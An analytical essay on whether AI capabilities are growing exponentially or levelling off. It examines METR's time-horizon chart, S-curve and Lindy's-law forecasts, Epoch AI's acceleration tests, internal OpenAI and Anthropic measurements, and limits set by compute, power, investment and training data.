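The errors can't show which growth curve is right either, because they depend too much on the fitting method. This model's error is 203.69, lower than the 339.93 of METR's exponential but higher than the single S-curve's. When Ge and colleagues replaced its two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.67. That version could have matched METR's error, because it becomes METR's plain exponential when γ₂ is zero. It did far worse because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the success or failure of individual attempts instead of to the time horizons.

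Their theorem concerns a simpler case, the product of k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα),

where x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Early on, every curve grows at a rate of 1. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product grows at a rate of k. As each curve levels off, the total rate falls by about 1. With three curves it goes from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero.

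Growth in such a product can only slow down, but growth on METR's chart has sped up. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while more recent models have doubled it in about four. Growth in the formula with base and reasoning can speed up, because the 1 in its brackets lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a lot later. The theorem leaves out that term, so although it shows how growth from several technologies can eventually end, it doesn't account for the trend that Ge and colleagues were trying to explain.

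### What later models did to the forecast

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice the curve's value at that time. According to tdko, METR's scores were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released before that date, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released after it. If the fitted curve passed between those scores, its ceiling was about three and a half hours.

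Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15, had already scored above the ceiling when the paper appeared. *How to game the METR plot* gives it a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this score alone didn't refute the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released the day after the date on the paper, then reached about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, and it notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. But for the single S-curve to hold, the new tasks would have to account for that whole difference.

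This counts against one fitted curve, not the whole paper. Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that data alone could not exclude either possibility. They left open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning would come. They were less careful elsewhere, stating in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth and calling progress "plateauing or possibly linear" in the conclusion. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

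The more cautious claim has independent support. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis from 2026, fits four growth patterns to METR's newer results. One is exponential, two grow faster, and one levels off. All four match the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ. Tasks that take a person a month come within AI's reach in September 2028 under the exponential pattern and in November 2027 under the fastest, but almost never under the one that levels off. A reader from METR suggested that including older models would separate the four patterns, but when the author added those models, all four still fit about equally well.

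The same analysis also used a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date stayed close to the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. METR's chart is therefore as poor a guide to whether growth will soon accelerate toward infinity as to whether it will soon level off.

Part of any bend may also come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI improved at a constant pace, its horizon would grow quickly over the first range and more slowly over the second, which could look like the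 approach to a ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

### Alexander's cases of plateaus called too early

In a May 2026 reply to Ge and colleagues, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten puts their paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", because the next model landed far above their curve. Official solar power forecasts, apparently those in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, come second. They repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. United Nations projections of birth rates come third. In countries where births were falling steadily, the UN kept predicting that the decline would soon slow.

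Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives examples of real plateaus, such as the airspeed record, and says that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year. His cases are stronger evidence when combined with the simulations by Sandberg and colleagues, which show why people who fit S-curves would tend to predict the bend too early.

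The essay argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either explain what will stop it or accept a default estimate of how long the trend will last. That is reasonable, but someone who confidently extends the exponential for another ten years should also explain why it will continue, since the chart supports that forecast no better.

### Lindy's law

Alexander takes his default from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He illustrates it with two geysers. One that last erupted 100,000 years ago is unlikely to erupt within the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago quite likely will.

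The rule follows from one assumption. If a trend has lasted t years and will last T years altogether, the present is a fraction t/T of the way through it. Suppose that this fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then

chance that the trend lasts more than T years in all = t / T.

Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so its age, t, is 7 years. The chance that it ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, which is the figure he gives. The chance that it lasts at least another seven years is 7/14, or 50 percent.

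The median is therefore seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the mean of this distribution is infinite because extremely long trends, though rare, are likely enough to dominate the calculation. With an exponent of 2, the mean would be seven more years, but the chance of an end within two years would rise to 40 percent and the median would fall to about three years. Alexander wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI, and nothing about AI determines the exponent.

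The starting date makes an even larger difference. Alexander says a trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was such a change, the present trend was only 20 months old when he wrote, and the same formula gives a 55 percent chance that it ends within two years. That end could also be a further acceleration, because the rule predicts when a trend will change but not in which direction.

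Lindy's law also assumes that people look at the trend at a random moment and know nothing else about it. Neither is quite true of AI. Debate about METR's chart grew because progress had been rapid and investment enormous, and both may be related to how long the trend can last. Additional knowledge can also show that the rule's prediction is absurd. The rule would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180, which we can reject because we know how people age.

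### Estimating a ceiling from its causes

Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than applying Lindy's law. In a town of 100,000 people, the first 50 cases of a new disease form an almost perfect exponential, and no curve fitted to them can show where cases will level off. But the disease can't infect more people than live in the town. If people mix at random and each patient would infect three others when nobody is immune, new infections start to fall once two-thirds of the residents are immune. A forecaster can work this out in the first week, long before the curve bends.

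*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that this method often gives the height of the ceiling but not the date of the inflection point. In an epidemic, that date depends on details such as who meets whom and whether people stay at home when they hear about the disease.

Forecasters can count planned AI data centres and the money available to build them. According to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, those who have done this think developers can keep expanding at the present rate for another few years. It is much harder to calculate how much the extra computing will improve the models' abilities. Models have improved in a regular pattern as developers added computing and data, but Alexander writes that forecasters don't understand why the pattern holds or whether it might simply stop.

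## What measurements of AI capability show

Past data can show whether AI progress has already sped up or slowed down, but they cannot predict a ceiling. Detecting a change of pace requires a scale that measures old and new models equally well. Such a scale is hard to find because tests that were too hard for older models are often too easy for newer ones.

### METR's series up to 16 hours

Lee lists time horizons from METR's chart of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives its horizon as roughly 16 hours and relays METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

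The noise comes from a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of four-hour tasks and 30 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve then crosses 50 percent at about 11 hours, with results on both sides to constrain it. If the model succeeds on 90 percent of both, METR has to extend the curve past most of its data, and a few lucky runs can shift the estimate by days. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its 50 percent point runs from 5 to 66 hours.

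METR's original study found that the time horizon of models from 2019 to early 2025 doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, or 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates are near four months, or 8-fold growth a year. These figures cover different periods, and the recent ones depend heavily on the last few models. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, six months apart, the horizon doubled every three months. That doubling time would be about eight months if the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, and about six weeks if it were at the top.

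A 50 percent chance of success is also a low standard for work that people rely on. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus points out that METR's tasks would still be hard enough for the newest models if METR required an 80 or 95 percent success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes at 80 percent, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

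METR's formula explains how the two figures can lie so far apart. At an 80 percent chance of success, its left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so

50 percent horizon / 80 percent horizon = 2^(1.39/β).

For Opus 4.5 this ratio is 10.7, which makes β about 0.4. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the model's odds of success by only a third, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a lot. The same curve would put the 95 percent horizon at about two minutes, though that is an extrapolation. The choice of success rate has less effect on the long-term trend. Witkin thinks the chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, but still notes in *Against the METR graph* that the rate of improvement is similar at 50 and 80 percent.

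### The same progress on two scales

On Epoch AI's estimates, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The line is nearly straight and looks much calmer than METR's hours do on an ordinary axis, yet the two agree closely. At 5 points to one doubling of the time horizon, a model with index score C has a horizon of

h = h₀ · 2^(C/5),

where h₀ is a constant. A gain of 14 points a year then doubles the horizon every 4.3 months, and a gain of 15 points every 4 months. If a score of 150 corresponds to 3 hours, as it does for GPT-5, then 160 corresponds to 12 hours and 170 to 48. Every ten points look the same on the index, but each ten adds four times as many hours as the ten before.

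Progress has therefore accelerated only if the index bends upwards or, equivalently, the doubling time on METR's chart gets shorter. Marcus notes that Mythos was not far off the index's trend. That is a good objection to claims of a sudden leap in May 2026, but it doesn't count against the exponential trend.

### Why percentage scores flatten

The logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for scores on a single benchmark has the form

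score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose D is 150, a is 0.2, and the best model starts at 120 and gains 15 points a year. Its score goes from 0.2 percent to 5, 50, 95 and finally 99.8 percent. In the last year it gains less than 5 percentage points, although its ability has grown as much as in any other year. Its share of wrong answers still falls by a factor of 19, but on a chart of percentages this is barely visible.

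The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100 percent, for instance if the answer key contains mistakes, and lucky guesses can keep the lowest score above zero. For one set of benchmark results, Epoch AI corrects for both by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing the result by the difference between the maximum and the guessing rate. If guessing earns 25 percent and the maximum is 95 percent, a raw score of 60 percent becomes 50 percent.

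### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study looked for acceleration in the index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML V2, in which models write code under tight restrictions. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line that could change slope once, and five curves that grew steadily steeper, the fastest of which was a hyperbola.

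Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI fitted each curve only to models released up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. A curve that fits random variation in past data tends to do badly on this test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases small upgrades more often can appear to be progressing faster. The broad result was the same each time.

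On three of the four measures, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Because METR's measure was already logarithmic, faster improvement on it means a shorter doubling time.

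Two separate lines describe steady growth with a single change of pace. Some of the continuously steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence that progress had sped up by early 2026, but it included no curve that approaches a ceiling, so it did not directly test whether an S-curve would have predicted better.

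Epoch AI is cautious in attributing the change to reasoning models. Within the same few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer, rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers), and have models write out their reasoning. The data can't separate the effects of these developments.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained them for much. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. Even so, the finding fits a wider concern that progress outside programming and mathematics may not have sped up at all. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover those two fields,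 where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

Later perplexity figures from OpenAI support the view that reasoning was responsible. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means that its predictions of the next token are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures this on the base model, before the training that teaches reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the figures as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then large gains from GPT-5.3 onward.

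If that reading is right, Ge and colleagues were correct that base models had slowed while reasoning sustained the trend, but the slowdown did not last. A curve fitted to the base models at the end of 2025 would have missed the recovery. However, scores in the series depend on how a model divides text into tokens, OpenAI used little held-out text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

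### A different curve for task difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AIs. Their Model 1 replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which may rise or stay level but not fall:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂(t)).

All the AIs share f and β and differ only in ability, α. The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, the range described earlier.

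Model 2 also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and it groups METR's tasks into 79 families whose members tend to be hard or easy together. It also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, all of an AI's attempts at a task should have had the same result in about 60 percent of pairings of an AI and a task. The actual share was 83 percent. Running the same task ten times therefore yields much less information than running ten different tasks once each.

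Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by fitting them on four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. Both new models did better than a version of METR's formula with a shared β on all 12 accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. The three methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise the recent part of the chart.

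More surprisingly, when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from Model 2 on a suitable scale, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. This makes the trend more credible but hours less credible as its unit. A reader who distrusts the hours can treat METR's straight line as a steady yearly gain in ability, much like the one on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

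Testing AIs on longer tasks would not necessarily make the time horizon a consistent measure of ability. Beyond 30 hours, there could be another range in which difficulty barely rises with length, so an AI's horizon might jump from days to weeks without much gain in ability. There could equally be a range in which difficulty rises steeply, so real improvement would barely lengthen the horizon.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

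Even a well-measured horizon on METR's tasks may overstate what an AI can do in a real job. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real jobs. A program scores every METR task, no task involves other agents, and few require conserving a limited resource or carry severe consequences for a single mistake.

Naam's November 2026 article estimates the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, he converted the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he instead used estimates for the models behind the companies' data, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also reports that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more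 slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion, not a METR measurement, and METR's tasks could not support such a figure at 80 percent. The ratios for matched models are fairer but still very large. They are no larger than some differences METR has found between types of task, such as the 40- to 100-fold gap for operating a computer through its screen.

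OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarises the results. Earlier figures are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, but "successful" there included tasks completed with help, and the hours were the time the agents took, not the time a person would need.

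METR's formula turns OpenAI's percentages into rough horizons. If the shorter group counts as tasks of 2.8 hours and the longer one as tasks of 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and it has hardly grown. But the 50 percent horizon has more than doubled in seven months, with a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's figure of four months. Neither estimate is precise, because there are only two groups of tasks, and the 80 percent figures extrapolate the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter group. Still, the contrast suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends heavily on the 80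 percent standard.

One reason may be that success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing software for running finished models. An average over such different jobs can't reach 80 percent until the agents improve at the hardest ones, however good they become at the rest. This limits anyone who wants to hand over a whole job, but it also means a steady 80 percent horizon can hide rapid improvement in many parts of the job.

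Naam discusses the objection that some research tasks may be impossible for anyone. METR's engineers completed most of its tasks, but a researcher can ask an agent to make a bad idea work. If a quarter of requests at every length were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 75 percent of the time. It would have no 80 percent horizon, because it would not reach 80 percent success at any task length.

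OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to delegate. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays the company's warning that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

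Naam's comparison is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks can do two days of ordinary research unaided, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is improving slowly at real work. To test that, a company would need to give successive models the same sample of real tasks and have the same people judge the results.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

Naam could make little use of data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its internal work. METR examined some of that data between August and October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the main evidence for a second acceleration, after the one that came with reasoning models.

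Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes its unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its overall judgement, METR allows more room for error and would not rule out 1.3 or 3. At the central estimate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

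According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

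dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of models, so part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time gain from size. This matters for forecasting because a one-time gain would put later models ahead of the earlier trend by a fixed amount, while faster growth would put them further ahead every year.

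Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details could help others go faster. METR saw the redacted material, so its judgement is worth more than the published graph alone, but nobody without that access can test it.

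OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a much smaller change. The Russian report estimates that it has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. METR's trend for Anthropic is 29 points a year, according to dprkay. Each company calculates its own index, so the points may not be equivalent. If they were, Anthropic would be gaining almost 13 points a year on OpenAI, or about two and a half doublings of the time horizon, but a different choice of benchmarks could produce part of that gap.

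### Slowing, steady or speeding up

Among measures covering several years, only individual benchmarks near their maximum show a clear slowdown, as they would at any pace of progress. OpenAI's base models may have stalled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but they have since improved. Scores on WeirdML V2 rose steadily throughout. The Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizon and the mathematics score sped up when reasoning models arrived. The index has since risen at a fairly constant rate, which is exponential growth when measured in hours. METR's newest readings are too uncertain to show whether the horizon's doubling time is still shrinking.

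Exponential growth is compatible with a single change of pace, whereas hyperbolic growth would require repeated acceleration. Anthropic's results could be hyperbolic, and its next releases will provide a partial test. If their scores on Epoch AI's public index keep rising at close to 29 points a year, a one-time jump at Mythos will no longer explain the results.

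## Whether compute, power, data and money can keep growing

The best models have gained a fairly constant number of points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while developers have trained them with several times as much compute each year as the year before. If developers can't keep increasing compute at that rate, progress will probably slow, even if AI ability has no inherent limit.

### What ten times the compute buys

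Scaling laws are regular patterns in how a model's errors fall as its developer adds compute and data. The Chinchilla formula, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, splits a language model's error in predicting text into an unavoidable part, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and an avoidable part. With the constants in their paper, each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable error. A hundred times the compute therefore cuts it to about half, and a thousand times to about a third. Each further 30 percent cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

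Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability index. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time a developer needs for each factor of ten is

12 · ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 17 months,

and the index rises by about 7 points a year. If compute only doubles each year, the same factor takes about 40 months and the index rises by 3 points a year. An improvement that used to take two and a half years now takes nearly six.

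In both cases, exponential growth in spending has produced linear progress, and slower growth in spending has produced slower linear progress. On a chart of index points, the line bends once, when spending growth slows, and then runs straight. Someone who saw only the bend might fit an S-curve to it and conclude that there is a ceiling, although this example has none. Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing, because chips keep getting cheaper. If a dollar bought 35 percent more computing each year, a developer with a fixed budget could buy ten times as much computing in a little under eight years.

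### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. Becker works at METR. In their model, the horizon depends on the product of training compute, C, and an algorithmic multiplier, A, which rises when better methods let the same chips do more. Finding better methods takes experiments, which use compute of their own, E:

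dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

METR's horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Within the model, this means that the horizon is proportional to (A · C)^γ for some constant γ, and that

growth rate of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute.

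Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so halving fivefold annual growth gives about 2.2-fold annual growth.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the company used the same methods to train models of several sizes. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with training compute along nearly parallel lines. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for models whose size and training text were out of balance. But the lines flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were converted from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that two families is a very small sample.

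One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay AI with a 50 percent chance of completing a month-long task from 2029 to 2033. For AI with an 80 percent chance, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the horizon doubles every four months for two years and every eight months after that, a milestone six doublings away arrives on time. One twelve doublings away takes six years instead of four, and one eighteen doublings away takes ten years instead of six. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, so it has more doublings to go before it reaches a month and would be delayed more.

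The main weakness of this forecast is that it starts from a doubling time of seven months, whereas later estimates are near four. For strict proportionality to hold, compute growth would also have had to speed up by about 75 percent. The arrival of reasoning models is at least as likely to explain the faster doubling, which would mean that a new method can lengthen horizons without a matching increase in compute. The model also assumes that research is limited by compute and not by labour, which excludes the possibility that AIs greatly speed up research by doing the work themselves.

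### Longer training runs and the latency wall

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the training compute of frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020 through more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029), after which longer runs will no longer contribute to growth. A developer planning a run beyond that limit could get a better model by waiting and starting with better chips and methods.

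The limit on the length of training runs is financial, and its effect is modest. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 18. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of past growth to longer runs, about a third since 2018, and on that estimate a tenfold increase would take 26 months. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

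Training also faces a stricter, physical limit. The chips must process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. Signals take time to travel between chips, so adding chips can't make an update instantaneous. Erdil (2024) estimated that moving data would start to hamper training runs of more than 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that runs would hit a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹. He thought developers might meet such limits about three years later, but that much larger batches could push the limits back because a run would need fewer updates.

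The wall is at a thousand times the compute at which the difficulties begin. Compute would take more than four years to grow that much if it increased fivefold a year, and ten years if it doubled annually. Chips would probably run short first. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would take nearly 3 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips of 2023, running at 30 percent of their peak speed for nine months. A run at the wall would take nearly 3 billion. Newer chips are faster, which lowers both numbers, but not enough to make signal speed the most pressing limit.

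### Waiting for data centres, power and chips

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from September 2025, argues that large projects take longer to build, and that this alone will slow growth. The essay estimates how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
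| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of delay. An investor could avoid these delays by paying for a thousandfold expansion at once, but would lose a fortune if AI failed to earn the money back. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to expand about tenfold at a time and to check the returns from finished products before each new expansion.

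Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute takes one year, and each later one takes a year longer than the one before. Compute would keep growing, but the rate would fall from tenfold in the first year to about 1.8-fold a year during the fourth step. After those four steps, which take ten years in total, compute would have grown 10,000-fold, compared with ten-billion-fold if every step had taken one year.

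OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that at that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Longer lead times may affect models later than they affect construction, because developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, though only until training uses all of them.

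The forecast is uncertain because lead times vary so much. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion was due to take four or five years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that wanted faster construction could remove other obstacles. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times, but still expects a slowdown.

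Electricity is one of the things developers must wait for. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) puts the total capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at its peak. A single site with 100 times the compute of Colossus would use about as much power as all of them together if chips became no more efficient. It would need new power plants, and the largest American ones have taken two to six years to build.

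Local opposition may add to the delay. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). A developer can look for another site but has to start again there.

Chip factories have the longest lead times. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, produced one to two million H100 chips in 2024. A $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, so TSMC would have to build new factories. Even upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, mostly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

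### How long investors will pay

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each bottleneck would allow. It concluded that AI could improve as drastically by the end of the decade as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. The study largely left open whether they would be.

Investors' willingness to fund AI has grown quickly, but it has limits. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion a year later. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

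Growth at the recent rate must end eventually. If the value of OpenAI's compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year from $15 billion, it would exceed the world's current annual output in eleven to twelve years. Growth could continue at that rate for longer only if world output increased enormously. Investors are likely to stop funding it well before then if revenue disappoints. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* adds that a war, a pandemic or political instability could also turn financial markets against AI, however capable the models are.

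A financial limit, unlike a construction delay, can take effect suddenly, and it can disappear if a new model earns far more than expected.

### Training data

Under the Chinchilla formula, the best way to use ten times the compute is to make both the model and its training text about three times as large. A thousandfold increase in compute would require roughly thirty times the text. Developers cannot increase the supply of good writing at will, and they have already used much of what people have put online.

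Developers can pay people to produce new data. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* describes the views of Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months. Ho argues that existing data barely cover most economically valuable skills, and that developers will have to spend more than $100 billion to collect the missing data. For example, he says even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30 percent of the time in complex bioinformatics analysis. Ho has an interest in the forecast because he is starting a business that sells such data, but his account is consistent with the faster progress in mathematics and programming.

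The amount of ordinary text available for training is limited by how much exists, while data for specialised skills is limited mostly by the money and time needed to produce it. Progress could therefore become uneven, with abilities levelling off in fields where good examples are expensive and rising in fields where a program can generate and mark millions of problems.

### The AI100 report

*AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), concludes that scaling produced the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but is running into shortages of data and compute. Smith (2026) lists this among the report's main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Developers are therefore turning to reasoning and to using more compute when a model answers. AI100 asks a panel of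 experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel for this report, which appeared on 10 November 2026.

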